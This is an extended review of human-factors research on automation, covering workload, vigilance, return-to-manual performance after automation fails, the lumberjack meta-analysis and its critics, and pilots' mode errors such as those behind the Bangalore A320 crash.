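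Operators can also change how they work to avoid a workload peak. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance* lists changed coping strategies among the unanticipated effects of automation. Anecdotal reports describe pilots switching off the automation after a runway change because they find this easier than reprogramming it. Operators who can do this limit the harm, but they take back all the manual work at the same busy moment.

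### Monitoring and underload

Even if nobody has to reprogram anything, somebody usually has to watch. In a 2008 review of vigilance, the ability to keep looking for rare signals over long periods, Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued that this kind of watching is demanding. People who perform vigilance tasks typically rate their workload as high on the NASA-TLX and report more stress afterwards. They also detect fewer signals as time passes, and the speed of blood flow to the brain falls along with their performance. Blood flow does not decline this way in people who look at the same display without having to detect anything, and the three researchers took this as evidence that the effort of detection was using up mental resources.

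In 2002, Mark Young and Neville Stanton published their theory of "malleable attentional resources", which proposes that a person's attentional capacity shrinks when a task demands too little. They tested it in a driving simulator in which automation could control the speed, the steering or both. Drivers also answered questions about figures on a screen when they had attention to spare, and the researchers recorded where the drivers looked. As the automation did more, drivers gave fewer correct answers for each second they spent looking at the figures. Young and Stanton inferred that the drivers had less capacity available when they had less to do.

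But the ratio would also fall if drivers with spare time looked at the figures for longer than they needed to. Dehais, Lafont and colleagues (2020), in *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance*, describe the theory as highly descriptive and difficult to turn into measurements, though they also criticise the idea that people perform badly only because they run out of resources, since this does not explain why undemanding tasks such as passive monitoring encourage the mind to wander.

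Distinguishing taskload from workload makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. In both, taskload is low because little happens. An operator who keeps searching for a rare fault must make a constant effort, so workload can be high. An operator who expects nothing to go wrong may stop searching, and then workload is low and attention is poor. Dehais and colleagues distinguish engagement, the effort a person puts into the goals of the task, from arousal, the body's readiness to respond. On that view, a bored operator and a strained one can miss the same alarm for different reasons.

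This reconciliation doesn't settle whether capacity shrinks. An experimenter could have some operators monitor automation for ten minutes and others for an hour, keep a third group moderately busy, and then give everyone the same demanding task. If the effort of monitoring uses up resources, the hour-long group should do much worse than the ten-minute group. If capacity adjusts to demand, both monitoring groups should start poorly compared with the busy group and improve as the task continues. Paying some operators for accuracy would help show whether the others lacked capacity or had stopped trying.

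Car makers face this problem in partly automated cars, which steer and control their speed while the driver must still watch the road. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) compared systems on sale around 2017. Most measured the driver's engagement by contact with the steering wheel or the car's position in the lane. In a Tesla, a message told drivers to hold the wheel. If they ignored it, the display began to flash, then the car beeped and slowed down, and its hazard lights were on by about 37 seconds after the first message.

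These warnings give the driver another small task. They may bring the driver's hands back to the wheel, but a hand on the wheel is weak evidence that the driver is looking for hazards. Cabrall and colleagues also surveyed what influential studies of human supervision recommended. About half proposed reducing how long people supervise or how much the automation does, while fewer than one in 20 suggested avoiding the supervisory role altogether. Around 70 per cent recommended supporting the supervisor's thinking or making better use of information from the surroundings.

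### Matching the aid to the overloaded resource

Reducing one kind of workload does not necessarily free capacity for another. Wickens's multiple resource theory holds that people have several partly separate capacities. Seeing and hearing draw on different ones, as do perceiving and acting. That is why most people find it easier to drive while listening to directions than while reading them. If the theory is right, automating a manual task will do little to help an operator who has too much to look at.

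Grant Taylor and colleagues tested this in 2013 with 60 undergraduates, who operated a simulated ground robot in a town. Participants drove the robot along a set route with a joystick while watching its video for armed enemies and a map for icons that appeared, disappeared or moved. The team deliberately made the driving easy, so most of the workload was visual.

For 31 participants, the automation was a sound that played whenever the map changed, but they still had to work out what had changed and press the right button. For the other 29, it was a driving aid that steered the robot along the route. Every participant completed four 24-minute scenarios, two with the automation on throughout and two with it switching on and off. The map alternated between easy periods, with four changes a minute, and hard periods, with ten changes a minute, more icons displayed and fewer icons moving at a time.

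| Average over all four scenarios | Sound alert | Driving aid |
|---|---|---|
| Map changes correctly identified | 55% | 42% |
| Enemies detected | 74% | 72% |
| Time pressure (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 65 | 51 |
| Effort (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 74 | 62 |

Participants identified 64 per cent of map changes with the alert on and 44 per cent with it off, a statistically significant difference. The driving aid raised the figure by only about three points, although it relieved participants of a whole task. This fits the idea that an aid helps most when it supports the overloaded sense. But the alert also told participants exactly when to look at the map, so it was bound to help more with that task than the driving aid, whatever resources either aid freed. A stricter test of the idea is whether people with the alert found more enemies because they could keep their eyes on the video, and the two groups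 hardly differed in how many they found.

Participants with the alert reported significantly more time pressure and effort, although the better-matched aid had been expected to feel easier as well. Their heart rate variability was also lower, which normally indicates more mental effort. Taylor and his co-authors suggest that the sound made people aware of changes they would otherwise have missed, so they tried harder to catch them. An aid can therefore improve performance by getting the operator to do more work.

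The driving aid had a different effect because it left participants with only the task of watching for signals. The team saw signs of disengagement in this group's heart rates and stress questionnaires, although the participants rated mental demand at around 80 out of 100. These results fit both Warm's finding that watching is demanding and the concern that monitoring makes people disengage.

Every scenario included some automation, so the experiment did not test whether either aid reduced workload compared with manual control. For that, the team relied on earlier experiments in which automation had reduced workload. Twice as much automation did not make the job feel easier in either group. In the alert group, average overall workload was 69.4 when the alert was always on and 69.3 when it was on half of the time. In the driving group, it was 66.3 with constant help and 63.9 with half as much.

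Taylor and colleagues also concluded that switching an aid on and off to match demand reduces workload only if the aid is of the right type. Heart rate variability suggested slightly less effort with the intermittent alert than with the constant one, and slightly more with the intermittent driving aid. But each intermittent aid responded to changes in demand three minutes late, so it was on for six of the 12 hard minutes and six of the 12 easy ones, which is no better than random timing. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether automation triggered by high workload helps, and the case for it has to rest on other experiments.

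### Dividing one task between pilot and computer

Automating only part of a task may save most of the effort while keeping the operator involved, or it may interrupt the operator for a decision the machine could have made. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, compared these possibilities by testing 12 experienced pilots in a flight simulator.

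The pilots followed a path shown on the display, corrected any of five lights and four gauges that went out of range, and dealt with targets on the ground. They did the first two tasks by hand in every trial. In the manual trials, they also found each target, identified its shape and chose the weapon. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot released the weapon. Under full automation, the computer handled the targets entirely, but the pilots still had to monitor it because they knew they would have to report afterwards how many targets it had correctly destroyed.

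Hancock expected pilots to perform best on the other two tasks under full automation, but to have a higher workload than under partial automation because they would be responsible for a weapon they did not control. After each trial, the pilots rated their time load, mental effort and stress. None of these ratings differed significantly between the manual, partly automated and fully automated trials.

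The pilots did respond to the lights and gauges faster under partial automation, averaging 3.28 seconds compared with 3.81 under full automation. Keeping the final decision therefore did not slow them down on this task, and watching the computer make it may have taken more attention than making it themselves. The evidence is thin, because there were only 12 pilots, the difference was barely statistically significant, and neither form of automation differed reliably from manual control on this measure.

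Hancock's flying results are inconsistent. The article reports that pilots followed the path more accurately when targeting was automated, and most accurately under full automation. But the average errors it prints are 1.19 for manual trials and 1.37 for automated ones, which would mean automation made their flying worse. The two figures may have been swapped, but readers cannot confirm this from the article, so the result should not count for either side.

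The lack of a difference in workload is also less informative than it seems. Manual trials lasted four minutes and automated trials six, and people tend to report more workload after longer tasks. Hancock points out that the extra two minutes may have cancelled out a real reduction in workload. Only about one target appeared each minute, and the pilots handled nearly all of them correctly in every condition. The task was so easy for these experienced pilots that automation could save them very little effort.

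### When automation does save effort

Automation is most likely to save effort when the task is routine and the operator can check the result much faster than produce it. In *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier research and found that automation reduces workload when it gathers or analyses information, or handles routine decisions and actions. They warn that in complex tasks where people may have to step in, full automation may barely reduce total workload or may produce spikes and troughs, a problem Lisanne Bainbridge described in her "ironies of automation" in 1983.

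Before the plan changes, the automation also has to save at least as much work as it took to set up, and the operator should be able to do the set-up during a quiet period. A flight management system meets both conditions on a long flight with a settled route, but neither when the runway changes ten minutes before landing. Developers can help by making the likely changes quick to enter, or by letting the crew prepare for a second runway while still cruising. Pilots could then change runways with one or two keystrokes, and the workload peak in the invented flight would largely disappear.

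It is reasonable to design an aid to relieve whichever capacity is in short supply, but Taylor's experiment gives stronger evidence that this improves performance than that it reduces workload. Before automating a task, a developer should find out whether operators are struggling to see, decide or act, and then measure the aid's effect on their other tasks as well. If operators perform better but report more effort, as they did with the sound alert, the aid may still be worth having for short periods, but it would be a poor choice for reducing fatigue on a long shift.

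Finally, automation reduces workload only if operators keep the capacity it frees. An employer can instead use that capacity to give each person more vehicles to supervise or to reduce the size of the crew. Reitsma (2025), in a thesis on automated support for the flight deck, treats automation as key to running airline flights with smaller crews. Whether smaller crews are feasible depends on how much work remains in the busiest minutes, since a crew large enough for the average workload could still be too small for the approach to landing.

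## What happens to performance when highly automated control fails?

A competent crew must be able to manage both normal flights and flights where the automation stops working or makes a mistake. More automation could improve performance on ordinary days but make it worse on the rare days when something breaks. Researchers who study these failures often measure return-to-manual performance, which is how quickly and accurately the operator does the task after the automation fails.

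### Why operators may struggle to take over

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), writing mainly about process plants, explained why taking over from automation is so hard. Designers who consider operators unreliable try to remove them from the system, but leave them the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate. These usually include taking over when the automation cannot cope, so operators must do the hardest part of the job without the everyday practice that made it possible.

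An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with very few adjustments, while an inexperienced one tends to overshoot the target, correct too far and overshoot again. Experienced operators are better at judging how much to adjust and when, but this judgement is especially likely to fade without practice. After years of watching a screen, a once-skilled operator may control the plant like a beginner. Such an operator has to wait to see what each adjustment does, and cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own last action. The extra corrections also add to the workload while the plant is already behaving abnormally.

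Knowledge of how the process works fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute, since people develop this knowledge by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge was concerned that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience.

Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Someone in manual control learns what is likely to happen next and what to do about it. This takes time, so manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from automation within seconds has very little of this knowledge.

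Automation can hide a developing fault. If a pipe leaks slowly, for instance, a controller may keep opening a valve to hold the pressure steady. The pressure gauge looks normal until the valve is fully open, and by then the leak may be large. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, although engineers often consider gradual failure an advantage.

She based her argument on earlier studies and did not test it in an experiment of her own. The effects she describes also develop at very different speeds. Operators can lose track of the process within minutes, but losing a manual skill may take months or years. An afternoon's experiment can therefore test her claims about running knowledge, but hardly any of her claims about skill.

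### The "lumberjack" pattern

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 experiments to examine workload, performance and situation awareness. They expected a higher degree of automation to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but to weaken situation awareness and make performance worse after a failure. They called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

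The experiments, published from 1990 onwards, each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported effect sizes that could be pooled, so the team worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, counting two results as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

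Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and participants perform best with the highest and equally well with the other two. Of the three possible pairs of conditions, two show better performance with more automation and one shows no difference. With the usual correction for ties, tau is 2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or 0.82. The team averaged the tau values across experiments.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Reported *p* |
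|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Routine performance on a secondary task | 8 | +0.29 | 0.04 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

The *p* value is the probability of an average at least this far from zero, in the expected direction, if the degree of automation made no difference. The evidence that routine performance improves is very strong, and the evidence that return-to-manual performance declines is reasonably strong. The result for workload is weaker than it appears in the table, because the article's test statistic of −1.28, with 12 experiments, corresponds to a *p* of about 0.11, twice the printed value. Workload ratings fell with more automation in six experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

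Situation awareness fell in five of 11 experiments and rose in two. The team also counted some errors as signs of poor awareness, such as following wrong advice without noticing it was wrong. This inference is reasonable, but it makes awareness partly a measure of performance. The pooled result therefore only weakly supports the idea that operators perform badly after a failure because they have lost awareness.

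The team's most specific finding concerned the point where automation moves from analysing information to choosing or carrying out actions. In the six experiments that compared conditions on either side of this point, the average tau for return-to-manual performance was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. The team concluded that if a poor takeover would be a serious problem, operators should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

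This recommendation is based on limited evidence. The results listed for individual experiments suggest that only two of the six measured return-to-manual performance, and Onnasch and Manzey worked on both. Without those two, the average for the remaining seven experiments would be about −0.17, too small to distinguish from zero with so few experiments. The boundary may still be important, but the evidence for it comes more from studies of wrong advice than from this calculation.

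Rankings also discard the size of each effect. When two conditions are compared, tau is −1 whether operators take half a second longer under the more automated one, if that difference is statistically significant, or lose control of the process altogether. The meta-analysis therefore shows how consistently performance declined after a failure, but a designer cannot use it to estimate how much worse the takeover would be. It also does not show whether the loss in performance grows steadily with each increase in automation.

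Students took part in all but four of the experiments. They had practised the tasks only briefly, so they had little long-established skill to lose. Any decline in their performance when they returned to manual control must have come mostly from what they were attending to and what they knew about the current situation. The loss of skill that Bainbridge described could make the decline worse for real operators, but experience could also help them recover from failures that students could not handle.

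### Wrong advice from a mostly reliable aid

The meta-analysis counted performance as return-to-manual only if the automation had broken down completely. Many failures are harder to notice because the automation keeps running but gives a wrong answer. The operator then has to recognise the error before responding to it.

Rovira and colleagues (2007) studied this in the battlefield simulation in which participants matched a friendly unit to the most dangerous enemy unit. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe the four kinds of help that participants received:

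- Information automation listed possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units, and left the choice to the participant.
- Low decision automation ranked all the possible pairings.
- Medium decision automation showed the three best pairings.
- High decision automation showed only the best one.

When the aid was right, participants chose more accurately, and decision automation helped them more than information automation did. The benefit grew as the aid went from a full ranking to a single recommendation. Reliable decision automation also made participants faster, which is valuable when the enemy may fire first.

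When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of decision automation but not with information automation. It fell even when the aid showed a full ranking instead of a single answer. Crocoll and Coury had found a similar difference in 1990 in an air-defence task, where imperfect advice did more harm as a recommendation than as information about the target's status. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that people who receive only information keep considering the underlying data because they still have to work out the value of each option, while people who receive a recommendation may stop looking for alternatives.

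This explanation is plausible, but information automation isn't safe in every case. If a sensor gives the wrong distance to an enemy unit, a participant can reason correctly from the list and still choose badly. The experiments support leaving the evaluation of options to the operator when the information is reliable but the recommendation may be wrong.

Wrong recommendations did more harm when the aid was correct 80 per cent of the time than when it was correct 60 per cent. Participants had less reason to doubt the more reliable aid, so they were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. The less reliable aid was not necessarily better overall. As a hypothetical example, suppose that participants accept every correct recommendation, but also follow 70 per cent of the wrong ones from the 80 per cent aid and 40 per cent of the wrong ones from the 60 per cent aid. They would then follow wrong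 recommendations in 14 per cent of all cases with the more reliable aid and 16 per cent with the less reliable one.

| Over 100 decisions | 80% reliable aid | 60% reliable aid |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 14 | 16 |
| Correct decisions | 86 | 84 |

The more reliable aid still produces slightly better results, but raising reliability by 20 points has raised competency by only two. A developer using the earlier formula for competency therefore cannot assume that operators will still catch the same share of errors when reliability rises.

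### Missed conflicts in air traffic control

Some automation fails by doing nothing. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of failure with 204 students in an air traffic control simulation. The students accepted aircraft into their sector, handed them off as they left, and prevented conflicts. Two aircraft were in conflict if they were going to come within five nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically.

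Half the participants had a lower degree of automation, which highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass safely, so the participant had to judge which ones to separate. The other half had automation that detected conflicts and issued a climb command to one of the aircraft. Everyone first practised resolving conflicts by hand for 30 minutes, then completed three 30-minute scenarios with automation. Both versions missed the same six of the 30 conflicts in these scenarios, without warning.

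With the higher degree of automation, participants took an average of 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the automation had missed, a small to moderate difference (0.46 standard deviations). In that time, an aircraft flying at 510 knots, a speed shown in the simulation, covers about 1.7 nautical miles, or a third of the minimum horizontal separation. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved.

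Participants with the lower degree of automation also raised more false alarms, by trying to separate aircraft that would have passed safely. Some of their speed may therefore have come from being more ready to intervene in general, and not only from a better understanding of the traffic. They also judged pairs of aircraft throughout the scenario, which was the skill they needed when the automation missed a conflict. This is consistent with Bainbridge's point about staying involved, but Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so they could not show that it explained the difference.

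Workload ratings were lower with the higher degree of automation, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). The experiment also did not measure how well participants detected conflicts in routine operation. It is therefore good evidence that takeover was slower, but much weaker evidence for the full lumberjack pattern.

The team paused the simulation every three minutes to ask participants to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement on ten-point scales. When a participant's workload was one point above their own average, the odds that they would resolve a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. Fatigue had a similar but smaller effect. These relationships did not differ reliably between the two degrees of automation. Higher workload was associated with more unresolved conflicts even under the higher degree of automation, which suggests that having too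 little to do was not the main reason participants struggled.

An adaptive system could use such ratings to change the automation's role before a failure occurs, but the evidence is not yet consistent enough to rely on. In an earlier experiment with 102 participants and the same highly automated system, the team found no effect of workload, but participants responded more slowly after their trust in the automation rose. In 2025 the team did not find this slowdown, and across both groups a rise in trust was associated with a better chance of resolving a missed conflict.

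### Professional operators in a nuclear simulator

Students who learn a task in a few hours may not respond as professionals do in a familiar control room. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack predictions with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. The crews worked through realistic procedures either without help from a computer system or with its help at one of three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction. Workload did not fall significantly, and performance after a failure did not significantly worsen.

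The two researchers had presented similar work in a set of slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), which reanalysed studies from the Halden Reactor Project. One was a 2002 experiment that compared four conditions and used the same awareness questionnaire. Situation awareness rose with more automation, but the increase was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.05). The negative effect on the operators' own ratings was clearer, as they reported more difficulty with the procedures and more problems associated with being "out of the loop", meaning no longer involved enough to follow what is happening.

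Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, welcomed a study with professional operators but rejected its conclusion. Their main objection was that the study tested failures of the plant rather than failures of the automation. A computer system guided operators through tests of the plant's pressure relief system. In the failure scenarios, a valve in the relief system did not close, but the computer system kept working. More help from a working computer system might well improve the response to a broken valve. A test of the lumberjack effect would require the computer system itself to stop working, suggest a wrong step or miss a critical change.

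This objection is convincing for the lumberjack effect. But operators need automation that helps them deal with broken valves as well as automation that does not break. Competency includes both, and in many plants equipment probably fails more often than the support software. If more automation improves routine work and leaves the response to a broken valve unchanged, that counts in its favour, even though it doesn't show how the crew would manage without the aid.

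The critics also objected to the measure of situation awareness, a questionnaire about which plant readings were important. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. General knowledge of the plant would help with the questionnaire, but the operator needs to know the current reading to respond to a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning had already defended the questionnaire because it was sensitive to differences between scenarios in another experiment in the same laboratory. That shows it measures something, but not necessarily awareness of changing values.

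Wickens and colleagues thought the operators' ratings deserved more weight, because the rating questions came closest to the problem under dispute. They also pointed out that each condition had only eight crews, possibly too few to reveal a real difference in performance. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether improvements in routine work came with worse performance after a failure.

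The operators' ratings are informative but inconclusive. Professionals may notice a loss of involvement before it affects their performance, and may work harder to compensate. They may also dislike an unfamiliar system for other reasons. Interpreting the unchanged performance requires knowing how large a decline the experiment could have missed. A result that rules out a delay of more than two seconds would reassure a plant's operator far more than one that allows for a delay of two minutes.

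In their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to each criticism and still warned designers that there was little evidence for the lumberjack model in complex work. In an earlier response to the researcher David Kaber, they had endorsed the view that simple and complex systems differ in kind. If that is right, more student experiments will not make predictions about a nuclear control room more reliable.

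They base their broader case on several experiments. The slides list four earlier experiments with pilots, air traffic controllers or military personnel, alongside two nuclear ones. None of those that measured situation awareness found that it fell with more automation, and none that measured return-to-manual performance found a decline. In another study, from 2009, automation took a simulated nuclear plant from cold start-up to half power, and crews stepped in when something failed. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the recordings for moments when crews had lost touch with the process and had experts examine 17 probable cases. They concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

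But the list also contains evidence that professionals are vulnerable to wrong advice. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested airline pilots in a full-scope simulator, and the 2014 meta-analysis cites their experiment as an example of better routine performance and worse performance when automation fails. The study has no entry in the column for return-to-manual performance, so counting only that column's entries leaves it out. Results from nuclear experiments are also mixed. Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures led to good performance and lower workload, but also lower situation awareness.

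### Weighing routine gains against rare failures

The best-supported claim in this dispute is that operators who receive recommendations are likely to do worse when the recommendations are wrong than operators who receive only information and decide for themselves. Experiments with both students and professionals point this way, and the explanation fits the pattern of errors. There is also reasonable evidence that, in simple tasks, operators take over more slowly from highly automated systems. It is still unclear whether trained crews in complex plants are slower too, because few studies have tested professionals and the best-known nuclear experiment did not make the automation fail.

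Even if a higher degree of automation makes failures worse, it can still increase competency overall. In an invented example of 1,000 occasions, the automation fails on ten. A system with a lower degree of automation makes errors on 10 per cent of routine occasions and 20 per cent of failures, while one with a higher degree makes errors on 3 per cent of routine occasions and 60 per cent of failures.

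| | Lower degree | Higher degree |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 990 routine occasions | 99 | 30 |
| Errors on 10 occasions when the automation fails | 2 | 6 |
| Total errors | 101 | 36 |
| Total harm if errors after a failure count 20 times | 139 | 150 |

The higher degree of automation prevents about two-thirds of the errors. If an error after a failure does 20 times as much harm as a routine error, though, the higher degree does slightly more harm in total. Let *p* be the share of occasions on which the automation fails and *k* the harm of an error after a failure, relative to a routine one. The higher degree then does less harm only if

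0.07 × (1 − *p*) > 0.40 × *p* × *k*

With *k* at 20, the two designs do equal harm when the automation fails on about 0.9 per cent of occasions. If it fails on 0.5 per cent, the higher degree of automation does less harm (90 compared with 120). A developer who has seen very few failures cannot estimate their frequency this precisely, so may not know which design is better.

The calculation also assumes that operators' performance after a failure stays the same. If Bainbridge is right about skill, their performance will get worse over years without practice, and a system that was the better choice when new may not remain so. Fewer failures would also mean fewer chances to practise recovering from them. She therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

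She suggests having operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Where that is impractical, they can practise on a simulator. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training also has to cover general strategies for solving problems. Teaching operators only to follow written procedures would prepare them poorly, since they are kept on to handle cases that the procedures leave out.

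Training cannot give operators more time to respond to a failure. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown when stopping the process is cheap and simple. An aircraft in flight cannot be shut down, so someone or something has to stabilise it. If a fault develops over several minutes, the operator may have time to work out what is happening. If it develops within seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic and reliable. Bainbridge argues that if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

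## What makes automation unpredictable to its operator, and what does that cost?

Human factors researchers call it an "automation surprise" when a system does what its designers intended but not what the operator expected. The operator may then intervene too late or counteract a system that was acting correctly. These surprises have several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, more training will not help a pilot foresee a turn that depends on data the cockpit never displays.

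### Where unpredictability comes from

Many automated systems have modes, settings that change how the system behaves or what an input means. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an airliner in which pilots enter vertical speed and flight path angle through the same display. The two kinds of entry look almost alike, and the active mode determines which one the computer processes the number as. At a ground speed of 140 knots, an aircraft descending at 2.5 degrees loses about 620 feet a minute. If the computer processes the entry as 2,500 feet a minute instead, the aircraft descends four times as fast.

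Each part of the automation also has its own modes, so the possible combinations multiply. Three subsystems with four, five and six modes can combine in 120 ways. Pilots will never encounter most of these combinations, but they have to know which one is active and what could change it.

Early autopilots changed mode only when a pilot selected a new one. A flight management system also changes mode when the aircraft reaches a target altitude, or when the pilot's settings would make the flight unsafe. On the Boeing 737-300, a pilot can select a rate of climb, but if that rate is too high to keep a safe airspeed, the computer switches to a different climb mode. In a two-person crew, the other pilot may also have changed the mode.

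Some of the automation's behaviour depends on inputs the operator cannot easily see, such as a sensor reading, a number on another page of the display, or the exact distance from a target altitude. The route planner in the Overfly example was an extreme case. An adaptive system that responds to signs of the operator's workload adds another hidden input, which was one of Billings and Woods's concerns.

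Other surprises come from gaps in the operator's knowledge. A US Federal Aviation Administration review of modern cockpits in the 1990s found that pilots too often had a limited understanding of what the automation could do and how it worked, according to the aviation journalist David Learmount. Kathy Abbott, who co-chaired the review team, said most pilots reported learning to handle the automation mainly on the job. Learmount also reported that they needed about a year of airline flying to become competent.

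These causes reinforce one another. A pilot who never notices a mode change cannot learn from it what triggers the change, so a poor display also keeps pilots from learning what they don't know about the automation. Many of the situations that would reveal what they don't know are also rare.

An engineer can list the conditions under which a conventional autopilot changes mode, even if the list is long, but this may not be possible for a system trained on examples. Retraining such a system can also make an experienced operator's expectations out of date.

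Even so, people can sometimes predict complex algorithms accurately. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski et al. (2026) asked 1,250 people to predict what various algorithms would do. Those who had fully worked out an algorithm's objective were right 97.5 per cent of the time, but only 11 per cent of participants worked it out fully or nearly so. Almost all of that 11 per cent had an algorithm that was "available, compact and aligned", meaning roughly that it followed a single familiar idea in the way people would apply it themselves. Of the participants with such algorithms, 61 per cent understood the objective well, compared with under 1 per cent of the rest. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people predicted an agent's next action more accurately after reading a suitable explanation of its behaviour. Participants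 in both studies only had to make predictions, whereas an operator has to predict the automation while doing other things.

### What airline pilots failed to foresee

Sarter and Woods studied the flight management system by collecting descriptions of automation surprises from experienced airline pilots and watching other pilots train for their first highly automated aircraft. They then designed an experiment around the difficulties they had found, and published it in 1994.

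Twenty airline pilots each flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen had flown the Boeing 737-300 in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in automated cockpits, while the other six were about to finish their training on that aircraft. An instructor acted as the second pilot and as air traffic control, and an observer recorded what the pilot did. At quiet moments, the researchers also asked the pilot what the automation would do next, or what the pilot would do if something went wrong.

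Most of the pilots had no difficulty with routine work, such as changing the route or entering altitude limits. They did much worse when they had to predict the system's behaviour or take control from it.

| Question or task | Pilots who answered fully |
|---|---|
| Abort the take-off at 40 knots | 4 of 20 |
| Name the two main mode indications to expect during take-off | 5 of 20 |
| Give the height at which the go-around mode becomes available | 5 of 20 |
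| Name all three ways to leave the approach mode | 3 of 20 |
| Explain how the computer holds speed in one type of descent | 9 of 20 |

The take-off question shows how an action that works in one mode can fail in another. During take-off in this aircraft, the autothrottle, which controls the engines, pushes the thrust levers forward to the planned setting. At 64 knots it stops moving them, and the pilot can reposition them by hand. Below that speed, if the pilot pulls the levers back to stop the aircraft, the autothrottle moves them forward again, so the pilot has to disconnect it first.

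Sixteen of the 20 pilots described the usual sequence of pulling the levers back, selecting reverse thrust and braking, without mentioning the autothrottle. Three of them noticed the omission when the researchers asked about it directly. Two were unsure and said they would hold the levers back just in case, which might have worked. Of the four who answered correctly, one thought disconnecting the autothrottle was standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

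Other pilots were surprised when the aircraft did nothing. Eight of the 20 engaged the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude, and the aircraft did not descend. Five of the six trainees, but only two of the 14 experienced pilots, entered a new target at least once without activating a mode that would use it. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots were treating the computer like a human colleague, who would understand that a new target is an instruction to go there.

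Experience helped with this kind of mistake, but only nine of the 14 experienced pilots could say what would happen if they selected too steep a climb. When the researchers removed the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the display from which the indication had disappeared.

Several pilots had not known about these gaps. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can work around what they don't understand by using a few familiar modes, which keeps the aircraft predictable to them on ordinary flights. This habit is sensible, and the experienced pilots often chose simpler modes at low altitude, where they had little time. But it leaves them unprepared when an unfamiliar mode becomes active, and it makes surveys a poor measure of how much pilots understand.

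The experiment is strong evidence that trained pilots could not foresee important parts of the automation's behaviour, but weaker evidence about the consequences on a real flight. The researchers chose events to expose problems, and some answers came from hypothetical questions instead of actions. They had no comparison group in a simpler cockpit and did not measure workload. The percentages therefore show how many of these pilots had gaps in their knowledge, but not how often airline pilots make such errors.

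### A mode error step by step

In their 1995 paper on mode errors, Sarter and Woods discuss the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore. The aircraft's automation had an "open descent" mode, which pilots could activate in three ways. They could enter a lower altitude and pull the altitude knob, or pull the speed knob while a mode for rapid climbs and descents was active. The third way contributed to the accident, and Sarter and Woods explain it as follows.

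1. The aircraft came within 200 feet of an altitude that the crew had entered earlier. The automation switched to a mode for levelling off there.
2. The pilot selected a lower altitude. While the levelling-off mode was active, this was enough to start open descent, without any pull on a knob.
3. The engines went to idle. In open descent, the automation controls speed by raising or lowering the nose instead of changing the thrust, and it does not apply the altitude limits in the programmed route.
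4. With no engine power, the aircraft could hold the selected speed only by descending very fast.
5. The crew discovered what had happened about ten seconds before impact. With the engines at idle, they could not recover in time, and the aircraft hit the ground short of the runway.

The automation followed its rules throughout. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know the aircraft was within 200 feet of the earlier target, and so had no reason to expect a mode change or check for one. Nobody can confirm this, but it would explain why an ordinary action had an unexpected result.

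Several things made this event hard for the pilot to predict. The mode had more than one trigger, and the relevant one depended on a distance that the pilot was probably not watching. The pilot acted but did not order the change that followed. Someone who knew the 200-foot rule and remembered the earlier altitude could have predicted the change exactly.

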